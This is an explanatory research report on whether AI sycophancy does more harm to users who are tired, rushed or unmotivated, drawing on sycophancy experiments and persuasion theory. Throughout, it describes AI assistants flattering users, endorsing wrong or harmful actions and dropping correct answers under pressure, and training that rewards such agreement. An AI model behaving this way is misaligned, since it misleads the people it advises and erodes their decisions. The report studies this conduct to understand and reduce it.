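# Does AI Sycophancy Do More Harm When Users Are Tired, Rushed or Unmotivated?

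## What sycophancy is, and the claim that tired or hurried users suffer most

AI sycophancy is agreement, validation or praise that an AI assistant gives because it suits the user, beyond what the evidence supports. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce written answers. People consult these assistants about work, money, illness and quarrels at home. Sycophancy became widely known as a problem in the spring of 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company released an update on April 25 that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later.

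Sycophancy may do more harm to users who are tired, rushed or not very interested in whether an answer is right than to those who are alert and careful, because they seem less likely to notice that the assistant's agreement is unearned. The idea is plausible, but few experiments have varied both the AI's sycophancy and the user's state, so most of the evidence for or against it comes from related research.

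An assistant that confirms a correct belief is not being sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only "inappropriate agreement", where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test with three conditions. The user must give a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a view of themselves; the answer must shift towards that cue; and the shift must make the answer less accurate, make it less balanced or leave out a correction the user needed. A warm tone does not meet these conditions, and neither does a change of answer after the user has supplied new evidence.

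Dictionaries define a sycophant as someone who flatters the powerful for gain. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a review of 70 papers, found that recent AI research mostly leaves out the motive and treats sycophancy as a pattern in what a model produces. Saying that a model gives an answer "because it suits the user" means only that the answer would have been different if the user had seemed to want something else.

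An AI assistant can be sycophantic about a claim, a choice or a piece of work. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives hypothetical examples of the first two. In one, a user says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the assistant replies that this is correct. In the other, a user plans to put all their retirement savings into one cryptocurrency because its price doubled last month, and the assistant calls this a great idea. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked AI assistants to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematical problems. The assistants commented more positively on the same text when the user claimed to have written it or to like it.

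A user can look up the capital of Australia, but not whether to leave a job or who was at fault in a quarrel. On such personal questions, Cheng (2025) warns that unwarranted affirmation can give people "an illusory sense of credentialing independent of merit". Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, and 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but the experts differed considerably over which behaviours count. On a scale from −3 to +3, they gave unwarranted praise an average of 1.74, and deference that shows only in tone or withheld criticism an average of 0.21.

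In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. If those people favour answers that agree with them, the model learns that agreement earns reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves mathematically that further training towards that reward makes the model agree with false beliefs more often wherever agreeing answers tend to score higher than corrections.

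How much human judges favour agreement is less settled. Among the experts in the survey, 88.7% named this kind of training as the primary cause of sycophancy. But when Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded three large collections of human preferences, they found only a weak preference for agreement. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the last, and the gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. A weak preference can still matter if training amplifies it, as with the withdrawn ChatGPT update. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which weakened the influence of its main signal.

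### Fatigue, time pressure and low motivation

In this report, scrutiny means the effort a user puts into checking whether an answer is right and whether its agreement with the user is deserved. A cognitive state is a temporary condition that affects scrutiny. Three such states matter for the claim, and they affect scrutiny in different ways. A tired user may have plenty of time and care a lot about the answer, but long mental work or lost sleep has made checking harder or more unpleasant. A user under time pressure may be fresh and careful but not have enough time to check. A user with low motivation has the energy and time to check but doesn't think checking is worth either.

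These states often overlap. A nurse near the end of a night shift with a patient waiting is both tired and rushed. It is still useful to distinguish them. According to Du and colleagues, careful evaluation of a sycophantic answer takes "greater cognitive resources and more time", and a person can be short of one while having plenty of the other. Extending a deadline helps a hurried user but not an indifferent one. Low motivation also differs from directional motivation, which is the wish to reach a particular conclusion. The man with the cryptocurrency plan wants the answer to be yes, and he may care about it intensely.

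Several lasting traits and separate conditions look like tiredness, hurry or low motivation. Psychologists call a stable tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking "need for cognition". People low in it may seldom check an answer, whatever state they are in, so the trait helps to predict who is at risk but not when. To show that a state matters, a researcher has to compare the same people in and out of it, or assign people to the two conditions at random.

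Low expertise is different from being tired or rushed. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices who solved problems with sycophantic chatbots, quotes a participant who believed the chatbot "should correct me" when they were wrong. A person can believe that without being tired, and a novice may miss an error no matter how long they look at it.

Emotional distress can affect the messages users send and the replies they hope for, as well as how carefully they check the answers. The assistant's answers change accordingly. OpenAI's account of its withdrawn update mentions "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" as well as flattery. A study that recruited people at two in the morning and found them easily influenced would have to determine how many were tired and how many were unhappy.

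### The argument in four premises

Du and colleagues come closest to a published statement of the claim. They distinguish a heuristic path, on which users trust the AI's feedback on the strength of mental shortcuts, from a systematic path, on which users ask whether the praise is accurate and are likely to distrust it if it clashes with what they know. Theirs is a theoretical paper with no experiment. Written out in full, the argument runs:

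1. A user who looked closely could detect unwarranted agreement.
2. Fatigue, time pressure and low motivation reduce looking closely.
3. Less scrutiny means more acceptance of unwarranted agreement.
4. What a user accepts in such a state, the user acts on or goes on believing.

If all four premises hold and nothing else about the situation changes, sycophancy does more harm to users who are tired, rushed or unmotivated. Any one of the premises could be false even if the other three are true.

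If close reading doesn't help users detect flattery, tired users are no more exposed to it than rested ones. There is some reason to think that close reading does help. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had people read transcripts of conversations between a user and a chatbot. The readers rated chatbots instructed to flatter as more sycophantic than those instructed to challenge, and they picked up on three separable features: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. But they were judging flattery aimed at someone else. Rehani and colleagues also point out that sycophancy may be harder to detect when a question has no clear right answer, as is the case with much of what people ask about their own lives.

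People can also notice flattery without discounting it, that is, without giving it less weight because they suspect the motive behind it. Dan Jurafsky, senior author of a study of advice on personal conflicts, says users know that models flatter them but not that the flattery is making them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic" (Stanford University, 2026). Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) interpret their results in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* more hopefully. People seem to correct for the amount of sycophancy they are used to and to be swayed only by more than that. If they are right, the correction may be a habit that takes little effort, which a tired person might keep. The argument that tired or hurried users suffer most would then be much weaker, even though users can detect sycophancy.

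It takes experiments to show whether being tired, rushed or unmotivated makes users scrutinize answers less, and the effect may differ among the three states. A short enough deadline reduces checking almost by definition, but tired people can sometimes compensate with extra effort when they see that a decision matters.

The claim that less scrutiny leads to more acceptance assumes that people reject bad answers because they scrutinize them. But a user who distrusts chatbots in general can also dismiss an answer without reading it, and one who skims may take in too little to accept anything. People can also read closely to find reasons to do what they already wanted, rather than to check whether the answer is right.

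The harm also depends on whether users act before they reconsider. Suppose an assistant tells an exhausted employee at midnight that her angry resignation letter is excellent. The harm is done if she sends it, but if she saves it and rereads it at breakfast, her tiredness may have led to nothing worse than a bad evening. On this point the argument is probably stronger for time pressure than for fatigue, since people are usually in a hurry because they have to act.

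### Harm as a product of three factors

The premises concern the user, but the harm also depends on the assistant and on the stakes. A simple way to keep track is to define the expected harm in a state *s* as

H(*s*) = p(*s*) × a(*s*) × L(*s*)

where p is the chance that the assistant gives a sycophantic answer, a is the chance that the user accepts it, and L is the average loss if the user acts on it. Where people accept an answer and then do nothing about it, the loss is zero and pulls the average down.

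The value of p varies a great deal with instructions and context. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that a model agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time by default and 54.8% of the time when instructed to put accuracy first. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. An assistant cannot see that a user is tired, but what the user writes may also matter. Ye and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic in which its model Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and in 9% of the others. Tired users might therefore get less sycophancy if they argue less, or more if they are irritable. This is a guess, because none of these figures comes from a comparison of tired and rested users.

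The loss depends on what the answer is about. Li and colleagues propose a severity scale that combines how badly a response departs from the truth with what is at stake, so a slightly generous comment on a poem ranks well below an endorsement of a dangerous plan. A user's state could change this factor too, if people ask an assistant different questions at the end of the day than in the morning.

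An invented example shows why all three factors matter. Suppose the assistant is sycophantic half the time, a rested user accepts 40% of its sycophantic answers, and the average loss from accepting one is £100. The expected harm is 0.5 × 0.4 × £100, or £20 per consultation. If fatigue raises acceptance to 60%, the expected harm rises to £30, as the claim predicts. But if tired users put off four in ten of those decisions until the next day and then decide against them, the average loss falls to £60 and the expected harm to £18. That is slightly less than for the rested user, even though the tired user accepts more sycophantic answers.

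### Why the claim needs an interaction

The product includes everything that goes wrong after a sycophantic answer, even what would have gone wrong anyway, since tired people also make mistakes with good advice. Finding the harm that sycophancy itself adds requires comparing the sycophantic AI with a candid adviser, an AI that gives the same judgement whatever the user seems to want.

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, offer a formal version of this standard, which they call pressure independence:

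π(· | P, C, Q) = π(· | ∅, C, Q)

Here π is the model's distribution over possible answers, Q the question, C the evidence, P the user's pressure and ∅ the absence of pressure. Pressure must not change the distribution when the question and evidence stay the same, but a change in evidence may. For example, a user who explains how the body absorbs and clears a drug gives the model a reason to reconsider, but a user who demands agreement because they are a doctor does not. Mohsin and colleagues also require that opposite evidence produce different answers, because otherwise a model that ignored everything would pass.

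In a hypothetical experiment, researchers recruit rested and tired users, give half of each group a candid adviser and the other half a sycophantic one, and count wrong decisions. The figures in this table are invented.

| Users | Wrong with candid adviser | Wrong with sycophant | Added by sycophancy | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 20% | 35% | 15 points | 2.15 |
| Tired, if the claim is false | 35% | 50% | 15 points | 1.86 |
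| Tired, if the claim is true | 35% | 60% | 25 points | 2.79 |

In the middle row, sycophancy raises the error rate by 15 points both for tired users and for everyone else, so it does no more harm to users who are tired. Tired users with the sycophant still make the most errors, getting half their decisions wrong, because fatigue and sycophancy each add errors separately.

The claim is true only if sycophancy has a larger effect on tired users than on rested ones. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor differs with the level of another. Here it is the difference between two differences, which is (50 − 35) − (35 − 20) = 0 in the middle row and (60 − 35) − (35 − 20) = 10 points in the bottom row. A study needs all four groups to calculate it. If the researchers gave everyone a sycophantic AI, they would see tired users do worse, 50% against 35%, but could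 not tell whether sycophancy contributed. If they tested only tired users, they would see that sycophancy harms them but could not tell whether it harms them more than rested users.

The answer also depends on what sycophantic AI is compared with. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares it with a neutral AI that presents several perspectives and, in two of its studies, with one that argues back. Conlon and Schwardmann included people with no AI, and found that even a sycophantic assistant can pass on enough useful information to improve some decisions. A tired person with nobody else to ask might be better off with a sycophantic AI than with nothing, but still worse off than with a candid adviser.

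Finally, the comparison depends on the scale. Researchers who study yes-or-no outcomes often report odds ratios. The odds of a wrong decision are the chance of being wrong divided by the chance of being right. Sycophancy raises these odds from 0.25 to about 0.54 for rested users, an odds ratio of 2.15, and from about 0.54 to 1 for tired users in the middle row, an odds ratio of 1.86. On this scale the effect is smaller for tired users, although sycophancy adds 15 points to the error rate of both groups. If tired users' error rate rises to 60% instead, the effect on them is larger on both scales. If it rises to between 50% and roughly 54%, the two scales give opposite results. At 52%, for example, sycophancy adds 17 points to tired users' errors, compared with 15 for rested users, but the odds ratio for tired users is about 2.01, which is still below 2.15.

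For a question about harm, percentage points are a better choice than ratios. If each wrong decision does about the same harm, percentage points show how many extra bad decisions sycophancy causes per hundred users, which a ratio does not show. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the data, because in that narrow band they could otherwise pick the scale that gives the answer they prefer.

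## What sycophantic AI does when the user's state is left alone

Whether fatigue or hurry makes sycophancy more harmful depends partly on how much harm it already does. Researchers have measured its effects on quarrels, political opinions, economic decisions and email writing. None of them deliberately made participants tired, rushed or unmotivated, so their results are averages over whatever states participants were in.

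### Quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed users' actions. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts such as faking a supervisor's signature, and 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all 2,000 cases. On average, the models endorsed the user's action in 51% of these posts and in 47% of the statements about potentially harmful acts. On the advice requests, human answers endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. These rates cover only answers that took a clear side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in a preprint with the same title that, depending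 on the model, 57% to 86% of answers to the advice requests took no clear side.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts. In one post, the writer announces a pregnancy to his parents at his brother's house, three weeks after the brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants read an AI reply that either defended the writer or agreed with the forum that he was in the wrong. In the third experiment, people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize, put things right or change their behaviour. The table shows the difference in average ratings between people who got the sycophantic AI and people who got the critical one.

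| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled AI or human | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and half of those who had used the sycophantic AI apologized or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had used the critical one. Neither a warm tone nor a label saying that an AI had written the reply significantly changed either rating. People who believed that a reply came from an AI trusted it less and thought it was worse, but it influenced them just as much.

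Few participants seem to have noticed the flattery. In their comments, they called the sycophantic chatbot objective, fair or honest about as often as they did the critical one. In the imagined conflicts, at least, the software made them go through the reply a paragraph at a time and write down their impression of it, so they had not simply skipped it. This is some evidence against the argument's first premise, that a user who looked closely could detect unwarranted agreement. It is not decisive, because nobody had asked participants to look for bias, and each saw only one chatbot and had nothing to compare it with.

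Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the effects of sycophancy varied with people's attitudes to AI, familiarity with it, how often they used it, age, gender, race and five broad personality traits, including conscientiousness. After they corrected for the number of tests, only attitude to AI made a significant difference: in the imagined conflicts with varied tone, sycophancy did more to convince people they were right if they liked AI. This difference did not appear in the live chat. In the experiment with labels, sycophancy also had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. But they could only form that opinion after reading the reply, so it may be a result of the sycophancy as well as a reason it worked.

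All of these are lasting traits or opinions, not cognitive states. The experiments could also have missed a fairly large interaction. Cheng and colleagues estimated that a warm tone changed the effect of sycophancy on people's belief that they were right by −0.07 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.51 to 0.38. If they had varied fatigue instead of tone and got an equally precise estimate, they could easily have missed a 0.3-point increase in sycophancy's effect.

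Every participant got either flattery or criticism, so it is also unclear how much of the effect comes from each. In the live chat, the researchers told one version of the model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The critical version condemns even users who behaved well, so it is not a candid adviser. The critical replies to the imagined conflicts come closer to candid advice, since they matched the forum's verdict. The researchers also considered neutral replies, but people often took them as approval.

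### Political opinions

A study of political conversations did have a group that got no relevant advice. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, as described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version instructed to validate their views, some with a version instructed to question them, and some with the unmodified model. The control group talked about cats and dogs.

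*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and increased their certainty by 4.04 points. A disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group, while GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity. These changes are small, but they followed a single short conversation. Sycophantic chatbots also made people more inclined to think they were above average in intelligence and empathy.

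The third experiment separated the effects of validation and facts. Some chatbots gave facts to support their agreement or disagreement, while others only agreed or disagreed. The sycophantic chatbot left people with more extreme views than the disagreeable one did when both gave facts, but there was no difference when neither did. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

This is a problem for the first premise. If a chatbot gives only the facts that favour gun control, a reader can check every one and find no mistake. To notice the bias, the reader has to know what the chatbot left out. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. The result also makes the effect of tiredness harder to predict, because facts can't persuade a user who is too tired to take them in.

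### Economic decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann obtained a very different result. Each of their 1,510 participants did ten of 30 tasks, such as estimating a tax bill, dividing money between a savings account and a stock fund, or deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. A random draw then determined whether they chatted with an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or neither before making their decision. Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one.

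If sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already favour, those who lean opposite ways should end up further apart. To test this, the researchers estimated

Choice = α + β₀·Up + β₁·T·Up + β₂·T·Down + ε

where Up and Down are 1 for people leaning towards a higher or a lower number and 0 otherwise, T is 1 for people who chatted, and ε is random error. The chat changes the gap between the two groups by β₁ − β₂. For the ordinary chatbot this was −0.113 − 0.103, or about −0.22 standard deviations. The gap without a chat was 1.03, so the chatbot closed about a fifth of it. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had expected the gap to widen.

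On tasks with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. Other tasks, such as deciding how much to give a stranger, have no right answer, so moving closer together on them is not necessarily an improvement. The chatbot narrowed the gap in moral tasks about as much as in others.

The additional sycophancy cancelled most of the benefit of the advice. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap shrank by only 0.03 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. A candid adviser might have brought people closer together than the ordinary chatbot did, but the experiment did not include one.

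Conlon and Schwardmann use a theoretical model to support their idea that people correct for the sycophancy they are used to. In the model, an AI has some information about the best answer but slants its message towards what the user already thinks. A user who knows roughly how large the slant is can decode the message by subtracting the slant.

In a made-up example, two people are deciding how much of £100 to invest. One leans towards £70 and the other towards £30, so they start £40 apart. The AI has information that supports investing £50, but it slants its advice towards each person's leaning. Each person corrects for the slant they expect, then settles halfway between the amount they first leaned towards and the corrected advice.

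| Actual slant | Expected slant | Advice received | Advice after correction | Final choices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | £10 | £60, £40 | £50, £50 | £60, £40 | £20 |
| £20 | £20 | £70, £30 | £50, £50 | £60, £40 | £20 |
| £30 | £10 | £80, £20 | £70, £30 | £70, £30 | £40 |
| £10 | £0 | £60, £40 | £60, £40 | £65, £35 | £30 |

The size of the slant makes no difference as long as people expect it. If it is £20 larger than they expect, the advice no longer moves them closer together, much as happened with the more sycophantic chatbot. People who expect no slant still move closer, but only half as far.

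The bottom row shows how a user's state could matter. If correcting for the slant takes effort and a tired person stops doing it, the tired person who leaned towards £70 would invest £65 on the sycophantic AI's advice but £60 on a candid adviser's. A rested person who corrects for the slant would invest £60 either way, so sycophancy would do more harm to the tired person, as the claim predicts.

The evidence for decoding is suggestive. People who used AI at least once a week moved closer together than those who used it less, which is what would happen if people learned from experience how much slant to expect. But frequent users may differ from others in many ways, and Conlon and Schwardmann call their analyses of mechanisms exploratory. The narrowing of the gap does not prove decoding either, because in the example even people who expect no slant move closer. If people do decode, they need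 only a rough idea of how much chatbots usually flatter. They would not have to detect flattery in any particular answer, so the first premise would matter less than it seems to.

People who chatted for longer also did not move any closer together than people who chatted briefly. This suggests that extra time to think was not what helped, but it is weak evidence about the effect of hurry. Chats lasted two and a half to four minutes, and participants could choose when to stop within those limits, so those who stopped early may just have had easier decisions.

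The experiment also provides weak evidence about fatigue. The median participant took an hour to finish, and the effects of the two chatbots showed no trend from the first task to the tenth. If an hour of decisions tires people, and tired people are more easily swayed by flattery, the more sycophantic chatbot should have pushed people further apart towards the end. But participants were also getting practice with the chatbots, which could have hidden this effect, and an hour of paid tasks is much less tiring than a night shift.

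### Approval and accuracy

Naveed and Fain found little sign that users notice when an AI is sycophantic and trust it less as a result. They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one instructed to put accuracy first, one with no special instructions, one mildly sycophantic and one strongly sycophantic. On a general knowledge test, all four got 53% or 54% of the answers right. In another test, a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. The version instructed to be accurate was right in 81.9% of its final answers, the ordinary version in 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic one in 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one in 8.7%.

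Two hundred people then discussed policy questions with one of the four, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On a five-point scale, they rated the accurate version 3.66 for respect on average and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. They also trusted the accurate version less than the ordinary one. The two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from the ordinary one in trust, respect or satisfaction, even though one of them abandons almost every correct answer under pressure. But people were discussing opinions, so they had few chances to catch a factual mistake.

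The chatbot version had little effect on what people thought and wrote. Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of the discussions, with no significant difference between versions. They lost confidence in 13.9% of discussions with the accurate version and 3.6% of those with the ordinary one, although the significance of this difference was borderline after correction for multiple tests. In a second study, 198 people got feedback from the chatbots on emails they had written. Those using the accurate version added more words than those using the mildly sycophantic one, but the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly. Naveed and Fain say the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

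Results from other studies differ on whether people like sycophancy. In the experiments on quarrels, people rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than critical ones. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. These results are compatible if people dislike being contradicted but gain little from extra flattery when the chatbot already agrees with them. The ratings may also have been slightly lower because a few people noticed when the flattery became excessive.

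### Why the results differ

The studies disagree about harm largely because they compared sycophantic AI with different things. In the first political experiment, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot ended up about five points more extreme than those who talked to the disagreeable one, but nearly half of that gap arose because the disagreeable chatbot made people more moderate. Some of the difference in the live chats about quarrels probably also came from the non-sycophantic AI's criticism. The economic experiment, by contrast, compared sycophantic advice with no advice.

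The chatbots also differed in how sycophantic they were. In politics, the chatbot that made attitudes more extreme was instructed to validate people's views, and GPT-4o without such instructions had no significant effect. In the economic tasks, even the more sycophantic chatbot did not push people further towards their own leanings, although it brought them together much less than the ordinary one did. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their tasks to 102 other models, including those behind the main chat products of September 2026. Every model gave more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, but none was as sycophantic as their more sycophantic chatbot, so their result for the ordinary chatbot is a better guide to everyday use. In quarrels, the sycophantic chatbot may be closer to everyday use. Cheng and colleagues also used instructions to make theirs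 sycophantic, but they checked that it took the user's side about as often as commercial models do.

There are good reasons to expect sycophancy to do more harm in quarrels than in economic decisions. A chatbot helping with a tax bill has all the relevant figures and can often calculate better than the user, but a chatbot told about a quarrel knows only one side of it, from someone who would probably like to be in the right. The sycophantic replies in the experiments on quarrels were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identities are involved, and their moral tasks were mostly about money and strangers. Some evidence suggests that the effects on relationships go beyond a single conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes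 a three-week study and reports that sycophantic AI changed how people approached those closest to them.

The experiments probably provide the least evidence about users who don't care whether an answer is right. Cheng and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check. Conlon and Schwardmann screened out 13.6% of their recruits for failing attention or comprehension questions, and offered a bonus to the half of participants whose conversations were most engaged and on topic. Naveed and Fain used software to reject irrelevant messages and careless emails. These measures make the data more reliable, but they also remove or motivate the people who would otherwise have paid the least attention.

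## When people weigh arguments and when they go by cues

Experiments on sycophantic AI have mostly screened out inattentive people, but psychologists who study persuasion have compared attentive and inattentive people since the 1970s. Their work produced Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model and Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model. Both theories explain when the arguments in a message change people's minds and when something else does, such as the speaker's charm. The classic experiments behind these theories used messages from people, so applying the findings to AI requires inference.

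### Two theories of persuasion

Petty and Cacioppo's theory starts from elaboration, which is how much a person thinks about the arguments in a message. Elaboration requires both motivation and ability. People are more motivated to think when the outcome affects them personally, or when they have a high need for cognition, the lasting tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. They are more able to think when they can concentrate, have enough time and know something about the subject. Since both are needed, a patient who cares intensely about a treatment but hasn't slept may think about a leaflet on it as little as a student who has no interest in medicine.

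People who elaborate a lot respond to the arguments with their own thoughts, and their opinion shifts depending on whether those thoughts are mostly favourable or unfavourable. Petty and Cacioppo call this the central route to persuasion. A bad argument can backfire on this route by making people think of objections. People who elaborate little take the peripheral route and go by cues, such as the speaker's warmth or confidence or the length of the message. The two routes are the ends of a scale, and most people use some of each.

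According to the theory, opinions that people form through careful thought also last longer, hold up better against counterarguments and better predict how people will behave than opinions based on cues. People who have worked through the reasons for a conclusion can recall them later, but those who agreed only because they liked the speaker have little reason to keep the opinion once the liking fades.

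Careful thought can still be biased. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* gives mood as an example. For people who barely think about a message, feeling good can be enough to make them agree. People who think hard may treat the feeling as evidence, or it may tilt the thoughts they have. Praise from a chatbot could work the same way. A tired user may take it as a sign that their plan is good. If the praise puts an attentive user in a good mood, they may think harder about the plan and come up with more points in its favour.

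Chaiken (1980) makes a similar distinction in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, between systematic processing, in which people work through the arguments, and heuristic processing, in which they apply simple rules from experience, such as that experts are usually right or that people generally agree with those they like. These rules save effort but lead to more mistakes, so people work through the arguments when being right matters more to them than saving effort. In later versions of Chaiken's theory, people keep thinking until they are as confident as they want to be. If that is correct, an assistant's agreement could make users stop checking early by making them more confident than their checking justifies.

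In these terms, time pressure reduces people's ability to weigh arguments, and fatigue probably reduces both their ability and their motivation. Time pressure, fatigue and low motivation should therefore all make people rely less on arguments and more on cues.

### Experiments with distraction and indifference

Researchers once thought that distraction made messages more persuasive, either because it stopped people from arguing back or because people who struggle to follow a message come to agree with it to justify the effort. Petty, Wells and Brock tested both explanations in *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda* (1976). Students listened to a message about tuition fees at their university while recording where an X flashed on a screen. The X flashed more often for some students, which made it harder for them to think about the message. Some students heard strong arguments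 and others heard weak ones.

Distraction made the weak arguments more persuasive and the strong arguments less persuasive. This is probably because distraction interrupts the thoughts people would otherwise have had, which are mostly objections when an argument is weak and mostly agreement when it is strong. The need to justify effort can't explain the result, because it should have increased agreement with both kinds of argument.

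In another experiment, distracted people relied more on the feelings a message had aroused. When they had more time to think, distraction no longer changed how much the strength of the arguments mattered. This suggests that a distracted user with no deadline may be able to compensate by taking longer.

Motivation has a similar effect. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, showed students a magazine advertisement with strong or weak arguments, endorsed by sports celebrities or ordinary people. The strength of the arguments mattered more to students with a reason to care about the product, and the endorsers' fame mattered more to the others.

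Chaiken's own experiments come closer to sycophancy, because the likable speaker in them flattered the students. In the first, students at the University of Massachusetts read an interview with a university administrator. He first called undergraduates either responsible and mature or irresponsible and immature. He then argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should switch to a trimester system, giving two or six arguments. Some students expected to discuss his topic at a later session, which gave them a reason to think about it, and others expected to discuss a different topic. The table shows how far the 183 students in the final analysis moved towards his position on a 15-point scale.

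| Students | After praise | After insults | Six arguments | Two arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected to discuss his topic | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Expected to discuss another topic | 2.6 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

The number of arguments significantly affected students who expected to discuss the topic, but the praise did not. Among the other students, only the praise had a significant effect. This pattern supports the theory less strongly than it appears to, because the claim about sycophancy depends on an interaction, meaning that the effect of praise has to differ between the two groups. That difference was not significant (p = 0.25), and neither was the difference in the effect of the number of arguments (p = 0.24).

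The second experiment did find a significant interaction. Eighty students at the University of Toronto read a proposal for a trimester system that would begin either in 1981 or in 1985, when it would matter less to them. The proposal came with either five arguments from an administrator who had insulted the university and the city or one argument from an administrator who had praised them. Students who thought the change was far off moved 4.7 points towards the flatterer's position and only 2.2 towards the critic's, even though students overall rated the flatterer as less sincere. Those who thought it was close moved 2.8 points towards the flatterer's position and 3.7 towards the critic's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

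These experiments are only a partial test of flattery. Chaiken compared praise with insults, so some of the difference may come from people's dislike of the critic. The second experiment changed the speaker's manner and the number of arguments together, so it can't separate their effects. The administrator praised students in general, whereas a sycophantic chatbot praises the user's own plan or essay.

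About ten days after the first experiment, a caller who claimed to be conducting a campus survey asked the students for their opinions again. The flatterer's influence had fallen from 2.6 points to 1.7 among students who had expected to discuss another topic, but it had not fallen among those who had expected to discuss his topic. This fits the prediction that opinions last longer when people have thought about the arguments, although it is one experiment with a fairly short delay.

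### What the theories predict about sycophancy

If these theories are right, the third premise of the argument about tired users, that less scrutiny means more acceptance, is not always true. It should be true of answers that offer little except praise. But a sycophantic answer can also contain good arguments that all favor what the user wants, and a user has to pay attention to be convinced by those.

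A simple formula shows when low scrutiny makes things worse. Suppose an answer shifts a user towards the conclusion they want by

shift = *e* × *A* + (1 − *e*) × *K*

where *e* is elaboration, from 0 to 1, *A* is the pull that the arguments have on someone who thinks them through, and *K* is the pull of the cues. A negative number means a pull away from the conclusion. The formula is a simplification that neither theory states in this form, and the figures in the table are invented.

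| Answer | *A* | *K* | Attentive user (*e* = 0.8) | Tired user (*e* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty praise | 0 | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Slanted arguments with praise | 6 | 4 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Candid answer that takes no side | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Candid answer with strong objections | −5 | 0 | −4.0 | −1.0 |

Empty praise shifts the tired user's views four times as far as the attentive user's. The slanted arguments affect the attentive user more, because that user takes them in.

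The harm that sycophancy adds also depends on what a candid adviser would have told the same user. Subtracting the candid answer's shift from the sycophantic one's gives

added shift = *e* × (*A*ₛ − *A*꜀) + (1 − *e*) × (*K*ₛ − *K*꜀)

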